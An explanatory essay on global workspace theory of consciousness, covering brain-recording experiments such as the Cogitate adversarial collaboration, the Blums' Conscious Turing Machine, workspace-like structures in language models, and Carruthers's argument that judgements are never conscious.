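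*Neural hypotheses derived from Global Workspace Theory* (1997), another of his papers, lists more pairs. A word that flashes too briefly to report can still affect how people respond to the next one. A skill such as driving needs close attention at first and very little after years of practice. People listening to one stream of speech can miss what is said in another. A theory of consciousness has to explain both the conscious and the unconscious side of each pair.

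The weakness of the method is that the halves usually differ in other ways too. A person who sees a word and says so has also made a judgement, stored a memory and prepared an answer, whereas someone who missed it has done none of these. If the first person's brain is more active, the extra activity may come from answering. The biofeedback example has no second half, because Baars described nobody who received the same feedback unconsciously. Nearly all the evidence from brain recordings shares this problem of separating consciousness from its consequences.

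### Ignition

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the theatre picture into a hypothesis about neurons, called the global neuronal workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) gives its latest version. Suppose a 9 flashes on a screen. Areas at the back of the brain analyse its lines and curves, and other areas may then identify the digit, all without the person being conscious of it. A weak signal fades at this stage.

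Meanwhile, other contents are active, such as the hum of a computer or a worry about lunch. They compete with the 9 because the workspace can hold only one at a time. If the 9 wins, brain activity grows abruptly about a quarter of a second after the flash. The areas that represent the 9 excite workspace neurons, which have long fibres and are densest in the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the parts of the temporal cortex that handle later stages of processing. These neurons send back signals that strengthen the original activity, which then excites them further. Dehaene and Changeux called this ignition. Once started, the activity can continue after the digit disappears from the screen.

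The long fibres also carry the 9 to areas that deal with speech, memory and planning, and this is the broadcast. The person can now say "nine", add four to it or remember it tomorrow. In his lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026), Dehaene adds that ignition lasts at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and involves only some of the workspace neurons. What the person is conscious of depends on which ones are active. If all of them fired together, the person would have an epileptic seizure.

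The theory therefore predicts that as a stimulus gets stronger, early brain activity should grow smoothly, while later activity should stay low and then jump at the point where people start to see the stimulus. At that point, the same stimulus should sometimes cause an ignition and sometimes not, with few partial responses. Ignition is also a candidate for property K, the mark of consciousness that Clark thought scientists might still discover.

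In the masking experiment that Dehaene uses to illustrate this, a digit flashed for 16 milliseconds. After a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds, letters appeared for 250 milliseconds as a mask. At the shortest delays people rarely saw the digit, and at the longest they usually did. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a series of waves at about 100, 167, 227 and 370 milliseconds. As the delay increased, the last wave grew in step with the proportion of digits people said they had seen.

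People can also miss a visible stimulus because they are busy with another one. In the attentional blink, people who have just picked out one target in a rapid series often miss a second one that follows soon after. In a lecture a week later, Dehaene (2026) described an experiment in which people rated how visible the second target was. The ratings fell into two groups, seen and not seen, and the late brain waves fell into the same two groups.

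Brain damage gives some evidence that frontal activity helps people to see, which recordings like these cannot show. Dehaene and colleagues tested 15 patients with damage to the left frontal cortex on masked digits. The patients needed a longer delay between the digit and the mask than healthy people did before they could see the digit. Even when they named digits as accurately as healthy people, they reported seeing fewer of them. But they did see the digit when the delay was long enough, so the damaged area cannot be essential, though the rest of the workspace may have compensated for the damage.

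### The wave that was about reporting

The late wave in the masking experiment, known as the P3b, proved less useful than it had seemed. The neuroscientist Michael Pitts showed people shapes while they were busy with another task. In the first phase, many did not notice the shapes. Pitts then asked about the shapes, so that people knew to expect them, and ran the same task again. In a third phase, people had to respond to the shapes themselves. Most people saw the shapes in the second phase, but the P3b was absent then and appeared in the third.

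A later masking experiment with faces found the same thing. In some blocks people reported whether they had seen a face, and in others they looked for a rare green circle and the faces were irrelevant. The P3b vanished when people were looking for the circle, but an earlier wave, at 200 to 300 milliseconds, showed the predicted jump in both tasks.

Dehaene now accepts that the P3b reflects what people do with a conscious content and is not a reliable sign that they have one. He counts the earlier jump as the ignition. The prediction of a sudden change therefore survived a fair attempt to refute it, but only because he now applies it to a different wave, more than a tenth of a second earlier. A theory is harder to test if its main event can be moved like this. Dehaene also looks for a stable pattern of activity that lasts for some time after 200 milliseconds. He and Pitts found one in Pitts's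 experiments even without a report, but in the experiment with faces it appeared only when people had to report.

### The Cogitate experiment

Supporters of a theory of consciousness tend to test it with their own methods. To avoid this, a group of researchers called the Cogitate Consortium had supporters of two rival theories agree on an experiment beforehand. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out what each theory predicted and what would count against it. Researchers who favoured neither side then collected and analysed the data.

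The other theory was integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Very roughly, phi is high if the network as a whole does something that its parts could not do separately. On this theory, consciousness needs no broadcast and no frontal cortex, and the theory's supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain. Neither phi nor the workspace is easy to measure, so the experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity would occur.

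*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The team scanned 120 of the 256 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where activity occurs but is slow. For another 102 they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields outside the head and is fast but less exact about location. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Their recordings were precise in both location and timing but covered only parts of the brain.

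Participants saw large, clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they watched for two rare targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, letters were irrelevant for that block. Participants didn't have to say whether they had seen anything, so brain activity that accompanied an irrelevant picture was unlikely to come from reporting it.

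Workspace theory's supporters had predicted that frontal activity would carry information about what people saw, and it carried some. With data from electrodes in frontal cortex, a computer could tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, whether or not the picture was relevant. With data from electrodes at the back of the brain, it was right over 95% of the time. But the frontal electrodes and the fMRI scans did not reveal which way a face was turned. Accuracy with MEG was 35%, where guessing would give 33%, and even that signal may have come from elsewhere in the brain. The team found no frontal activity that identified the particular face or object. People plainly saw all these things, so a workspace that broadcasts whatever is conscious should have contained them.

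The second prediction did worse. It held that ignition happens when a picture appears and again when it disappears, because the workspace has to be updated each time. Of 655 frontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. A looser search found one that did, but its responses came too early. Ferrante and colleagues considered this the most serious result for the theory. The same analysis had found responses to disappearance in visual areas, and the frontal electrodes had responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) agrees that weak measurements cannot explain the missing frontal responses.

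The theory also predicted that frontal cortex would briefly synchronise with the areas that specialise in faces and objects. The electrodes showed no such synchrony at the predicted time on the measure both sides had agreed on. A different measure showed it for both faces and objects, but the team turned to that measure only after the agreed one had shown nothing, so this result deserves less weight.

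Integrated information theory did no better overall. As it predicted, some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, but at only 25 of 657 electrodes. The lasting synchronisation among those areas, which matters more to the theory, did not appear.

### The defence and the later tests

Defenders of the workspace replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* that the experiment had confirmed more than it refuted. A brief burst of frontal activity followed a picture's appearance within the 200 to 800 milliseconds they had predicted, even when the picture was irrelevant and regardless of how long it was shown. They also pointed out that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment had no unconscious condition to compare, although the theory is about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

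Dehaene adds that visual areas go on responding to a picture even under general anaesthesia, so their lasting activity is no evidence of consciousness. He attributes the missing information about identity and orientation to coarse recordings. When researchers recorded from frontal neurons in monkeys, they could tell which of 10 to 15 pictures the animal was looking at, even when the picture changed every tenth of a second. This is a reasonable defence, since a single electrode in a patient picks up signals from many neurons at once. But it also means that the human data cannot support the claim that frontal cortex contains every detail a person sees.

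Dehaene explains the missing response to a picture's disappearance by saying that people had probably stopped thinking about the picture and did not notice it go. This explanation has some basis in the 2023 protocol, which specified that the second ignition would occur only if the person consciously detected the disappearance. But the theory's supporters had agreed to count the absence of a second ignition as a failure, and had allowed that experience might continue smoothly from one ignition to the next. Dehaene now suggests that the experience itself may have been as brief as the frontal burst, a much more surprising claim about someone looking straight at a face.

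He tested this suggestion with Alex Lepauvre, Lucia Melloni and another colleague in *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026). The psychological refractory period is the delay in dealing with the second of two things that come in quick succession. If a picture occupies the workspace, it should slow down a decision about a sound. The pictures did slow people down when they appeared, even the ones that required no response. When they disappeared, the effect was very small, and Dehaene thinks people's expectations may explain it. So the pictures seem to have occupied the workspace only briefly, as his reply to Cogitate requires. But the experiment measured how long a picture interferes with another task, which shows how long people were conscious of the picture only if being conscious of something means having it in the workspace.

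The consortium's second experiment compared seen with unseen pictures, which the first had not done. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, had people play a difficult video game while faces and objects appeared in the background. On rare trials, a signal half a second after a picture prompted them to report whether they had seen it. According to Dehaene, brain responses to seen and unseen pictures differed from about 200 milliseconds, with a further difference from about 350. The P3b came only after the signal to report. These results fit a two-stage account in which awareness comes fairly late, but scalp recordings are a poor guide to whether a frontal network was broadcasting anything.

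In *Sequential neural dynamics*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) also found two stages, using rapid series of images that people perceive as a single combined event. The brain first registered the images separately. A different pattern of activity then accompanied the combined experience, 400 to 600 milliseconds after the series began. If people become conscious of such a series only at that point, the brain could have the delay that the Stalinesque reading of colour phi requires. But the pattern also accompanied people's reports, so the result has the same weakness as the P3b.

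All experiments of this kind depend on sorting people into those who saw a stimulus and those who did not, usually by asking them. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* suggests that their answers can be misleading. In one experiment, 29% of participants said that they had noticed nothing unusual when an extra red line appeared. As a group, they still did better than chance when asked whether the line had been on the left or the right, and further analysis suggested that people tend to say no when they are unsure. Some of them may therefore have been faintly conscious of the line. Workspace theorists have used inattentional blindness to argue that consciousness requires attention, and that argument is weaker if people who say they noticed nothing are sometimes only unsure.

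*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for the next test of the two theories against each other, this time in monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can record from individual neurons, which could settle the dispute about missing detail in frontal cortex.

### Is broadcast only access?

Even if all the predictions had come out right, many philosophers would still object that the theory explains access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. Broadcast could explain why Ruth can describe the sunlit kitchen, compare it with the other one and remember it next week. It is harder to see why broadcasting information should make remembering the light feel like anything.

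Block, who drew this distinction, also thinks that people experience more than they can access. He relies on a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. If Sperling used a tone to signal which row to report just after the letters disappeared, they could name about three of the four letters in that row, whichever row it was. Block concludes that they had experienced all twelve letters in some detail, although only a few could enter the workspace.

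A defender of the workspace theory can say that the other letters were still unconscious, and that the tone determined which ones became conscious. Dehaene mentions similar experiments in which a cue brings back a stimulus that has already gone. He thinks we are under the illusion that we are conscious of everything in front of our eyes, and that this is why we fail to notice large changes in a scene or our own blinks. Both accounts predict the same reports, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The disagreement is very similar to the one about whether a picture shown for a second and a half is experienced for that long.

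Baars wrote that global access "may be a necessary condition for consciousness", and that nobody yet knew what would be sufficient. Dehaene and Naccache go much further, claiming that being conscious of information means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They expect the puzzle about experience to disappear once science has explained access in enough detail, and they suspect that people who disagree still believe in something like a soul.

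The suspicion is unfair to many of their critics. Block thinks experience is a biological process in the brain, but doubts that broadcast is the right process. Tononi's theory also gives experience a physical basis, without a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache may be right that the puzzle will disappear, as the puzzle of what makes things alive mostly did, but so far this is a prediction.

They also discuss a possible counterexample from Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues at the company Anthropic, who found something like a workspace in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It consists of the internal representations that the model is ready to put into words, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this workspace while the model was working on a Spanish text, it named the language as French and gave the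 franc as the country's old currency, but kept writing in Spanish. The change affected flexible reasoning but not routine processing, and the theory says much the same of conscious contents in people.

Dehaene and Naccache expect some critics to conclude that the theory must be false because Claude has a workspace but obviously has no experience. That conclusion depends on already knowing that Claude has no experience. The discovery also doesn't show that Claude is conscious, unless one already accepts the theory. Dehaene and Naccache point out important differences between Claude and the brain, including that the model has no body, keeps no lasting memory of its conversations and largely lacks the loops that sustain activity in a human workspace.

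The objection is less of a problem for the theory's account of thinking. To deliberate, a person needs contents they can compare, put into words and act on, and broadcast might supply these even if it does not explain experience. In that case, the broadcast allows Ruth's memory of the morning light to influence her choice, and it remains unclear whether the way the light felt adds anything.

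## What it means for consciousness to coordinate

People who accept the broadcast view sometimes say that unconscious processes do the thinking and consciousness only coordinates them. "Coordinate" can refer to at least three jobs, and an evening in Ruth's kitchen might involve all of them. One is choosing a new content to share, as when she is listening to the radio and the smell of burning onions takes over. Another is carrying out steps in order. To adapt a recipe for four people to feed six, she halves each quantity and then adds that half to the original amount. A third is settling a conflict between two plans of action, as when she lifts a hot dish out of the oven and keeps hold of it despite the urge to let go.

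In a given theory, consciousness may do only one of these jobs. Alternatively, unconscious processes may do the job, and consciousness may be merely where the outcome appears.

### Choosing what to share

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum worked out in detail how an item is chosen for the stage. Their Conscious Turing Machine is a simplified version of Baars's theatre and is not intended as a model of the brain. It has about 17 million unconscious processors and a stage that holds one item at a time. The stage does no computing, and Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, call it "merely a buffer and broadcasting station". They removed Baars's director because the processors can supply any questions and instructions.

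The Blums illustrate the machine with a woman at a party who cannot remember an acquaintance's name. One processor submits the question "What's her name?", which reaches the stage and is broadcast to all the others. A second processor retrieves the memory that the two met in a neuroscience class. After that is broadcast, a third retrieves the memory that the acquaintance is interested in consciousness. Another submits the wrong suggestion that the name begins with S. Later, one submits T, which leads another to submit "Tina" with great certainty. By then the woman is driving home, and she has no idea how she found the name. In the Blums' account, a series of broadcasts could add up to reasoning because each one changes what the processors submit next.

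At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor submits a chunk, which consists of a short message, the processor's address, the time and a weight. The size of the weight shows how important or certain the processor rates the message, and its sign shows whether the news is good or bad. A processor that makes a mistaken suggestion learns to give its suggestions less weight in future.

The chunks then meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each chunk's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined weight, so a chunk of weight 8 has an 8 in 12 chance of beating a chunk of weight 4. The winner adds the loser's weight to its own before the next round. Suppose four chunks have weights of 8, 4, 3 and 1. In the first round, 8 meets 4 and 3 meets 1. The winner of the first match enters the final with a weight of 12, and the winner of the second with a weight of 4.

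| Weight | Chance of winning the first match | Chance of then winning the final | Chance of reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8/12 | 12/16 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4/12 | 12/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

In the top row the two 12s cancel, leaving 8/16, the chunk's own weight divided by the total. The same cancelling happens in a tournament of any size. Blum and Blum (2021) state this as a theorem in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*. If the score is additive, meaning the winner of a match moves on with the sum of both scores, each chunk's chance of reaching the stage is its own score divided by the total of all scores.

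It therefore makes no difference which chunks meet first, which matters because a brain cannot move its processors around to make the draw fairer. If winners kept only their own weight, the chunk with weight 8 would reach the stage about 51% of the time in this draw, but about 62% of the time if it met the chunk with weight 1 in the first round.

Some scores that look reasonable are not additive. Suppose the machine added good and bad weights and scored each chunk by the size of the result. If a chunk of +100 competed with one of −100, the winner would advance with a score of zero and lose to almost any other chunk. The Blums imagine someone who spots a ten-dollar bill just as another person picks it up. With this score, neither the pleasure nor the disappointment would ever become conscious, which they think unlikely. Adding the sizes of the weights and ignoring their signs avoids the problem.

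The machine can also have a temperament, set by a fixed number *d* between −1 and 1. Each thought's score is then the size of its weight plus *d* times the signed weight. If *d* is 0.5, a thought about the morning light with a weight of +4 scores 6, and a thought about the longer journey with a weight of −4 scores 2. In Ruth's position, this machine would be three times as likely to become conscious of the light as of the journey. If *d* is 1, a thought with a negative weight cannot reach the stage while any competing thought has a positive one. The Blums call such a machine manic.

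The tournament is random because, if the heaviest chunk always won, a chunk of weight 1,024 would never reach the stage as long as another processor kept submitting one of 1,025. With the biased coin, each wins about half the time.

The machine is slow by human standards. A tournament among 17 million chunks takes 24 rounds, or 2.4 seconds at ten ticks a second, whereas Dehaene puts ignition at about a quarter of a second. The Blums reduce the tournament to 0.8 seconds by putting eight chunks in each match.

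In this machine, an unconscious tournament chooses which chunk reaches the stage, so consciousness does not do the choosing. But the Blums point out that a decision may not be final when it becomes conscious, because other processors had proposed different ones. If "take the flat on the hill" reached Ruth's stage, a processor with information about bus timetables could still submit an objection. No processor could arrange this exchange on its own, because none has access to what the others are submitting.

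With practice the machine relies less on the stage. When two processors have their chunks broadcast one after the other, a direct link forms between them, and they can then communicate unconsciously. The Blums use this to explain why riding a bicycle takes full attention at first and very little later. The machine needs the stage mainly for problems that its links cannot yet handle, so an experienced machine with its broadcasting station switched off could continue with the skills it had already acquired, as an "unconscious zombie".

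### Small and artificial workspaces

The Blums' machine is huge, but a workspace, as usually defined, can be small. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses an example from the neuroscientist Adrien Doerig and his colleagues, in which two neurons are connected to a small group of neurons that excite one another. Either of the two can send a signal to the group, which can keep the signal going and pass it to both. Hardly anyone thinks this network is conscious, but according to Doerig and colleagues, it meets workspace theory's criteria for consciousness.

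A defender could require a minimum size or living tissue, but without a reason for it, the requirement just removes an awkward case. A defender could also accept that the network is very slightly conscious, but would then have to explain how experience changes as a workspace grows, and whether a small workspace inside a larger one has its own experience. Restricting the theory to healthy adult humans avoids these problems, but the theory then no longer explains what consciousness is. Albantakis is sympathetic to integrated information theory, which also implies that some very simple systems are conscious. Her objection is that workspace theory has no precise rule for deciding which systems qualify.

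This is a serious problem for Dehaene and Naccache's claim that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in the workspace. The Blums face it too, because they state as an axiom that the machine has a unified experience when all its processors receive a chunk at once. This assumes the connection between broadcast and experience without explaining it. The objection is weaker against the claim that consciousness serves to coordinate, since the tiny network does coordinate its two neurons. But anyone who makes that claim has to say which kinds of coordination need consciousness, given that such a simple network can coordinate.

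A system can also have a workspace and make no use of it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) trained small language models in which one module had information about who was holding each object and another had information about where each person was. The two could communicate only through a broadcast, and answering "Where is the football?" required information from both. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replaced the first module's message with its message from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the receiving module didn't use the message, it would answer "room". If it passed on a finished answer, it would give "kitchen". It would answer "hospital" only if it combined "Bill" with its own information about where Bill was, and that was the answer in 97% of cases. But another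 model passed on finished answers, even though only its training data differed from that of a model that combined information. In a design where one module could read everything, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct after He and Wu cut the modules off from the broadcast.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, looked for something like a workspace in existing models that answer questions about pictures. When they altered a concept inside a model, its answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning often changed to match. They do not claim that the models are conscious. Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, proposes a workspace shared by several language models but reports no experiments. One of the models picks the winning thought, which brings back the director that the Blums had removed.

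These results make it harder to infer where thinking happens from the existence of a workspace in the brain. Even if frontal cortex broadcasts whatever Ruth is conscious of, the broadcast might bring separate pieces of knowledge together, or it might only pass on an answer that one specialist had already produced.

### Putting steps in order

In some tasks, one step cannot finish properly without the result of another. The psychologist Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene studied this with a simple two-step task in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and then said whether the result was larger or smaller than five. In four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene analysed response times, made people answer at set moments, showed another number beforehand to see if it influenced the answer, and masked the digit so that people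 did not consciously see it.

People carried out the two steps roughly in order, but they began the comparison before they had finished the addition. At first they compared the wrong number, the digit on the screen. If the digit is 4 and the task is to add two, the correct answer is "larger", because the sum is 6. A comparison that starts too early uses the 4 and favours "smaller". So the brain starts the next step before it has the result of the last one, unlike a strictly step-by-step computer program.

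When the digits were masked so that people did not consciously see them, people could still carry out either operation on its own but could not chain the two. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control.

A weak signal might explain this just as well. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes, and a masked digit carries just enough information for each step to come out right 60% of the time. Both steps will be right in 36% of trials, and both will be wrong in 16%, when the errors cancel out. The final answer will then be correct in 52% of trials, which is very hard to distinguish from guessing. The experiment also hid the starting digit, not the sum of 6 that comes between the two steps. It suggests that people cannot run the two steps from a digit they have not seen, but leaves open whether they have to be conscious of the 6.

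Passing on a result takes effort even when everything is visible. In two experiments reported in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two quick tasks in succession, which were sometimes independent and sometimes chained. Chaining slowed people down beyond the usual delay from doing one task after another, and it made their response times more variable.

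Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and two colleagues proposed a mechanism for such sequences, which they called the human Turing machine. The original Turing machine, described by the mathematician Alan Turing in the 1930s, is an idealised version of a clerk doing calculations. It reads one symbol, follows the rule for that symbol, writes something down and moves on. In the human version, the brain has many rules of the form "if these contents are active, do this", and checks them all at the same time. Neurons build up support for each rule until one rule reaches a threshold. That rule alone then changes what the person perceives or holds in memory, and the next round begins.

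This could also explain the early comparisons. One rule would replace the 4 with a 6, and another would compare whatever number is active with five. If support for both builds up at once, the second rule will start by comparing the 4.

In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a small network that adds numbers by counting. To add three to two, it puts the 2 in the workspace, sends it three times through a module that adds one, then sends the result to an output module. The simplest version got every sum right, and one that read handwritten digits got 90% right. When training left out some numbers, the simplest version handled those numbers better than two standard types of network in all but one comparison. Those networks were also small and trained on the same sums, so the result is weak evidence about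 today's large language models.

In this network, a separate controller puts the steps in order by learning which module to open and when, while the workspace holds the number between steps. If the brain works in a similar way, people are conscious of the results that pass from one step to the next, but whatever decides the order could be unconscious. The Blums' machine has no such controller, and any order comes from how each broadcast affects the next tournament. The human experiments fit either design, because they support a role for consciousness in passing results along but no clear role in deciding what comes next.

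### Settling conflicts between actions

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella began by observing that people are conscious of some conflicts in the body and not of others. If a speaker's lip movements do not match the sound, the listener often hears a syllable that is a compromise between the two, without noticing any conflict. But a swimmer holding her breath under water is conscious of the urge to breathe in, and someone carrying a hot dish is conscious of the urge to drop it. Morsella's explanation is that the last two conflicts are about what to do with the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will. Several systems in the brain can act on these muscles at once, and may push them toward different actions.

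In his passive frame theory, consciousness allows these systems to influence the same action. The frame is everything the person is conscious of at one moment. When Ruth carries the dish, the frame might include the pain in her fingers, the sight of the table and the thought of dinner all over the floor. The systems that control her muscles all respond to this frame, and their combined responses determine what she does.

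Morsella calls the frame passive because the contents in it do not reason or choose. Ruth's fingers hurt just as much when she has a good reason to ignore the pain, such as not dropping the dinner. He has compared consciousness to an interpreter, who passes on what two people are saying but takes no part in their argument. This is a narrower role than Baars gives consciousness, so if Morsella is right, even less of the thinker claim is true. If Ruth holds on to the dish, her conscious mind has presented both the pain and the dinner, and unconscious systems have weighed one against the other.

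The examples show that people are conscious of such conflicts, but not that consciousness helps to settle them. People also settle some conflicts over skeletal muscles almost without noticing. For example, speaking and breathing both need the chest muscles, and speakers fit their breaths between phrases. People are well practised at this, so perhaps a conflict becomes conscious when routine control is not enough, whichever muscles it involves.

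A larger difficulty is that people are conscious of much that has nothing to do with movement. Someone lying still in the dark can add up bills or go over an old argument. Morsella could answer that consciousness evolved to control action but operates all the time, and that silent speech is close to a plan to speak. This might explain why people are conscious while they do sums in bed. But if the frame also lets them carry a number from one step to the next, it helps with arithmetic too, even if it first evolved to control action.

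### Multiplying 17 by 24

Mental arithmetic is a good test of the claim that consciousness does nothing but coordinate, because the steps are easy to tell apart. To multiply 17 by 24, Ruth might split 24 into 20 and 4. Seventeen times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, which add up to 408.

Much of this is hidden from her. She does not know how she remembered that four sevens are 28. She could have multiplied 17 by 25 and taken away 17, but she probably split the 24 without consciously considering any other method. Still, these hidden processes could not have reached 408 separately. Unless Ruth has learned the answer by heart, she cannot simply remember it. She has to keep the 340 in mind while she works out the 68, and then add the two.

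One view is that the conscious sequence serves the thinking but is not part of it. If Ruth did the sum on paper, she would rely on the paper to store the 340. If someone secretly changed it to 350, she would end up with 418. Yet nobody would say the paper had done any multiplying. Consciousness might be like the paper, storing each result and making it available to the processes that do the arithmetic. The Blums' stage, which only stores and broadcasts, fits this comparison well. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and denies that judgements and decisions are ever conscious.

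The opposite view is that the sequence is the thinking. Without it, Ruth would have facts such as four times seven and rules for using them, but she would not be multiplying 17 by 24. People walk even though no single muscle contraction is walking. Similarly, Ruth can think through the sum even if every step relies on processes she is not conscious of. The Common Model of Cognition, which collects what researchers broadly agree a humanlike mind must contain, treats planning this way. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model has no separate module for planning. Plans come from a series of cycles, each about 50 milliseconds long, that act on a shared working memory.

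The comparison with paper also leaves out that a content in the workspace is supposed to set off the next step itself, whereas marks on paper have no effect until someone reads them. He and Wu found this effect in their language models, where the transplanted message changed the answer by changing what the receiving module looked up in its own memory. When they left the message in place but restored the module's original look-ups, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. If the 340 has a similar effect on what Ruth retrieves next, it does more than a written note would.

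But this argument is better support for calling the sequence thinking than for calling all of it conscious. While Ruth works out the 68, she is probably not conscious of the 340. It only has to be retrievable, like the silently spoken word in Baars's example. A workspace that holds one item at a time could not hold the two numbers separately. In the Blums' machine, every processor keeps a record of every chunk broadcast, so a processor that adds could take the 340 from its record when the 68 arrives. The machine would have to broadcast the 340 once, unless it had already formed a link that could deliver the number unconsciously.

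On the workspace account, an unpractised person would never get to 408 without consciousness. So it is misleading to say that consciousness "only" coordinates if this means that the thinking would have gone ahead anyway. The word is fair if it means that no separate conscious calculator works alongside the unconscious processes. Practice can make the sequence of steps unnecessary. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen mention that children often begin by adding one several times and later remember the sum. Someone who had memorised 17 times 24 would have the answer at once, with nothing to coordinate.

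Ruth has no memorised answer about which flat to take, so her choice is more like the unpractised sum. She needs the rent to be available when she thinks about the light. But she has no rule for combining £150 a month with a sunny kitchen, as she does for combining 340 with 68, where she could also check the result on paper. The process that turns rent and light into a preference may be as hidden from her as the retrieval of 28, and that process decides which flat she chooses.

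## Can a judgement or decision be conscious?

Ruth cannot observe how her brain weighed the sunny kitchen against £150 a month, but she feels sure of the outcome. At some moment she chooses the hill, and that decision seems to be a conscious event. Most people in the debate accept that much of the process of thinking is unconscious, but Peter Carruthers argues that its products, judgements and decisions, are always unconscious too. If he is right, very little of the thinker claim is true.

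### Looking for the thought

Psychologists at the University of Würzburg in Germany ran into this problem in the early 1900s, when they gave people small mental tasks and asked them to describe everything they experienced. Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. His subjects described sensations, sometimes images, and then the answer, but nothing they could identify as the act of judging. A few years later, Karl Bühler asked people whether they understood difficult sayings, and they often reported a definite thought with no words or pictures in it.

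Other psychologists rejected these reports. Wilhelm Wundt objected that nobody can think hard and observe the thinking at the same time. Edward Titchener said his trained observers in America did find faint images and sensations when they thought. Neither side could check what the other's observers had experienced.

Marbe's and Bühler's findings have opposite implications for Carruthers's claim, though they are often presented together. Marbe's experiment with weights suggests that judging leaves no trace in experience, in which case Carruthers may be right. But Bühler's participants said they were conscious of thoughts that had no words or images, and if this is possible, he is wrong.

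In the 1950s the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley wrote that "no activity of mind is ever conscious". One of his examples was that thoughts come to people in grammatical sentences, although nobody experiences arranging the subject and verb. His claim is about mental processes, so the finished sentence could still be conscious, and perhaps the finished thought as well.

In the interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, the psychologist Steve Ayan suggested to Carruthers that people are conscious of their ideas once they have them, even if they may not know where the ideas come from. Carruthers answered that "having a thought" usually means hearing a few words in one's head or seeing an image, and he agreed that these are conscious. But he uses "thought" more narrowly, for judgements, decisions, intentions and goals. In his view, people find out about these only by interpreting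 the words and images.

### The argument from broadcast

In *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), Carruthers gives two arguments for this conclusion, each based on a different theory of consciousness. One is based on global workspace theory, which he accepts as an account of access consciousness.

1. A mental state is conscious only if the brain broadcasts it.
2. The brain broadcasts only what attention has strengthened.
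3. Attention works by strengthening or suppressing activity in sensory areas of the brain.
4. So the brain broadcasts only contents in a sensory format, such as sights, sounds, images and inner speech.
5. Judgements and decisions have no sensory format.
6. So judgements and decisions are never conscious.

The second premise relies partly on inattentional blindness experiments, so it has less support if the participants were faintly conscious of what they said they missed.

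For the third, Carruthers describes in *Attention, conscious experience and working memory* (2015) a network in the frontal and parietal cortex that directs attention. It sends signals to areas that process features such as shape and movement, including, in his view, the primary visual cortex. He thinks people use the same network to keep something in mind after it has gone. He reports that whenever researchers have scanned people doing this, they have found content-related activity in at least one sensory area, and that magnetic pulses to those areas make people worse at the task. Yet people could do many of these tasks by keeping an abstract number or concept active, if the brain could do that.

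The fifth premise is easier to accept. Ruth's judgement that the flat on the hill is worth the money has no colour or pitch, and a Finnish speaker could make the same judgement without using any of her words. Carruthers calls such states amodal, meaning they do not belong to any of the senses.

In *Why all conscious thinking is sensory based*, Carruthers uses evolution to explain why people can reason even about prime numbers and the size of the universe only by way of pictures and sounds. On his account, mammals and birds already used attention to select what they saw and heard, and some used the same system to imagine what would happen if they did something. When human beings began to think about abstract matters, they had to use it too, because evolution builds on existing systems. He compares this with having two arms, since evolution could not simply have added a third even if people's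 lives had come to depend on it.

The brain might still have another workspace, where abstract thoughts become conscious without any sensory format. Carruthers admits that a lack of evidence does not rule this out. In *Working memory and fluid g*, he reasons that if people used a second workspace for conscious reasoning, differences in how well it works should explain much of why some people solve unfamiliar problems better than others. But he argues that intelligence does not depend on two workspaces.

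### Can a thought travel with an image?

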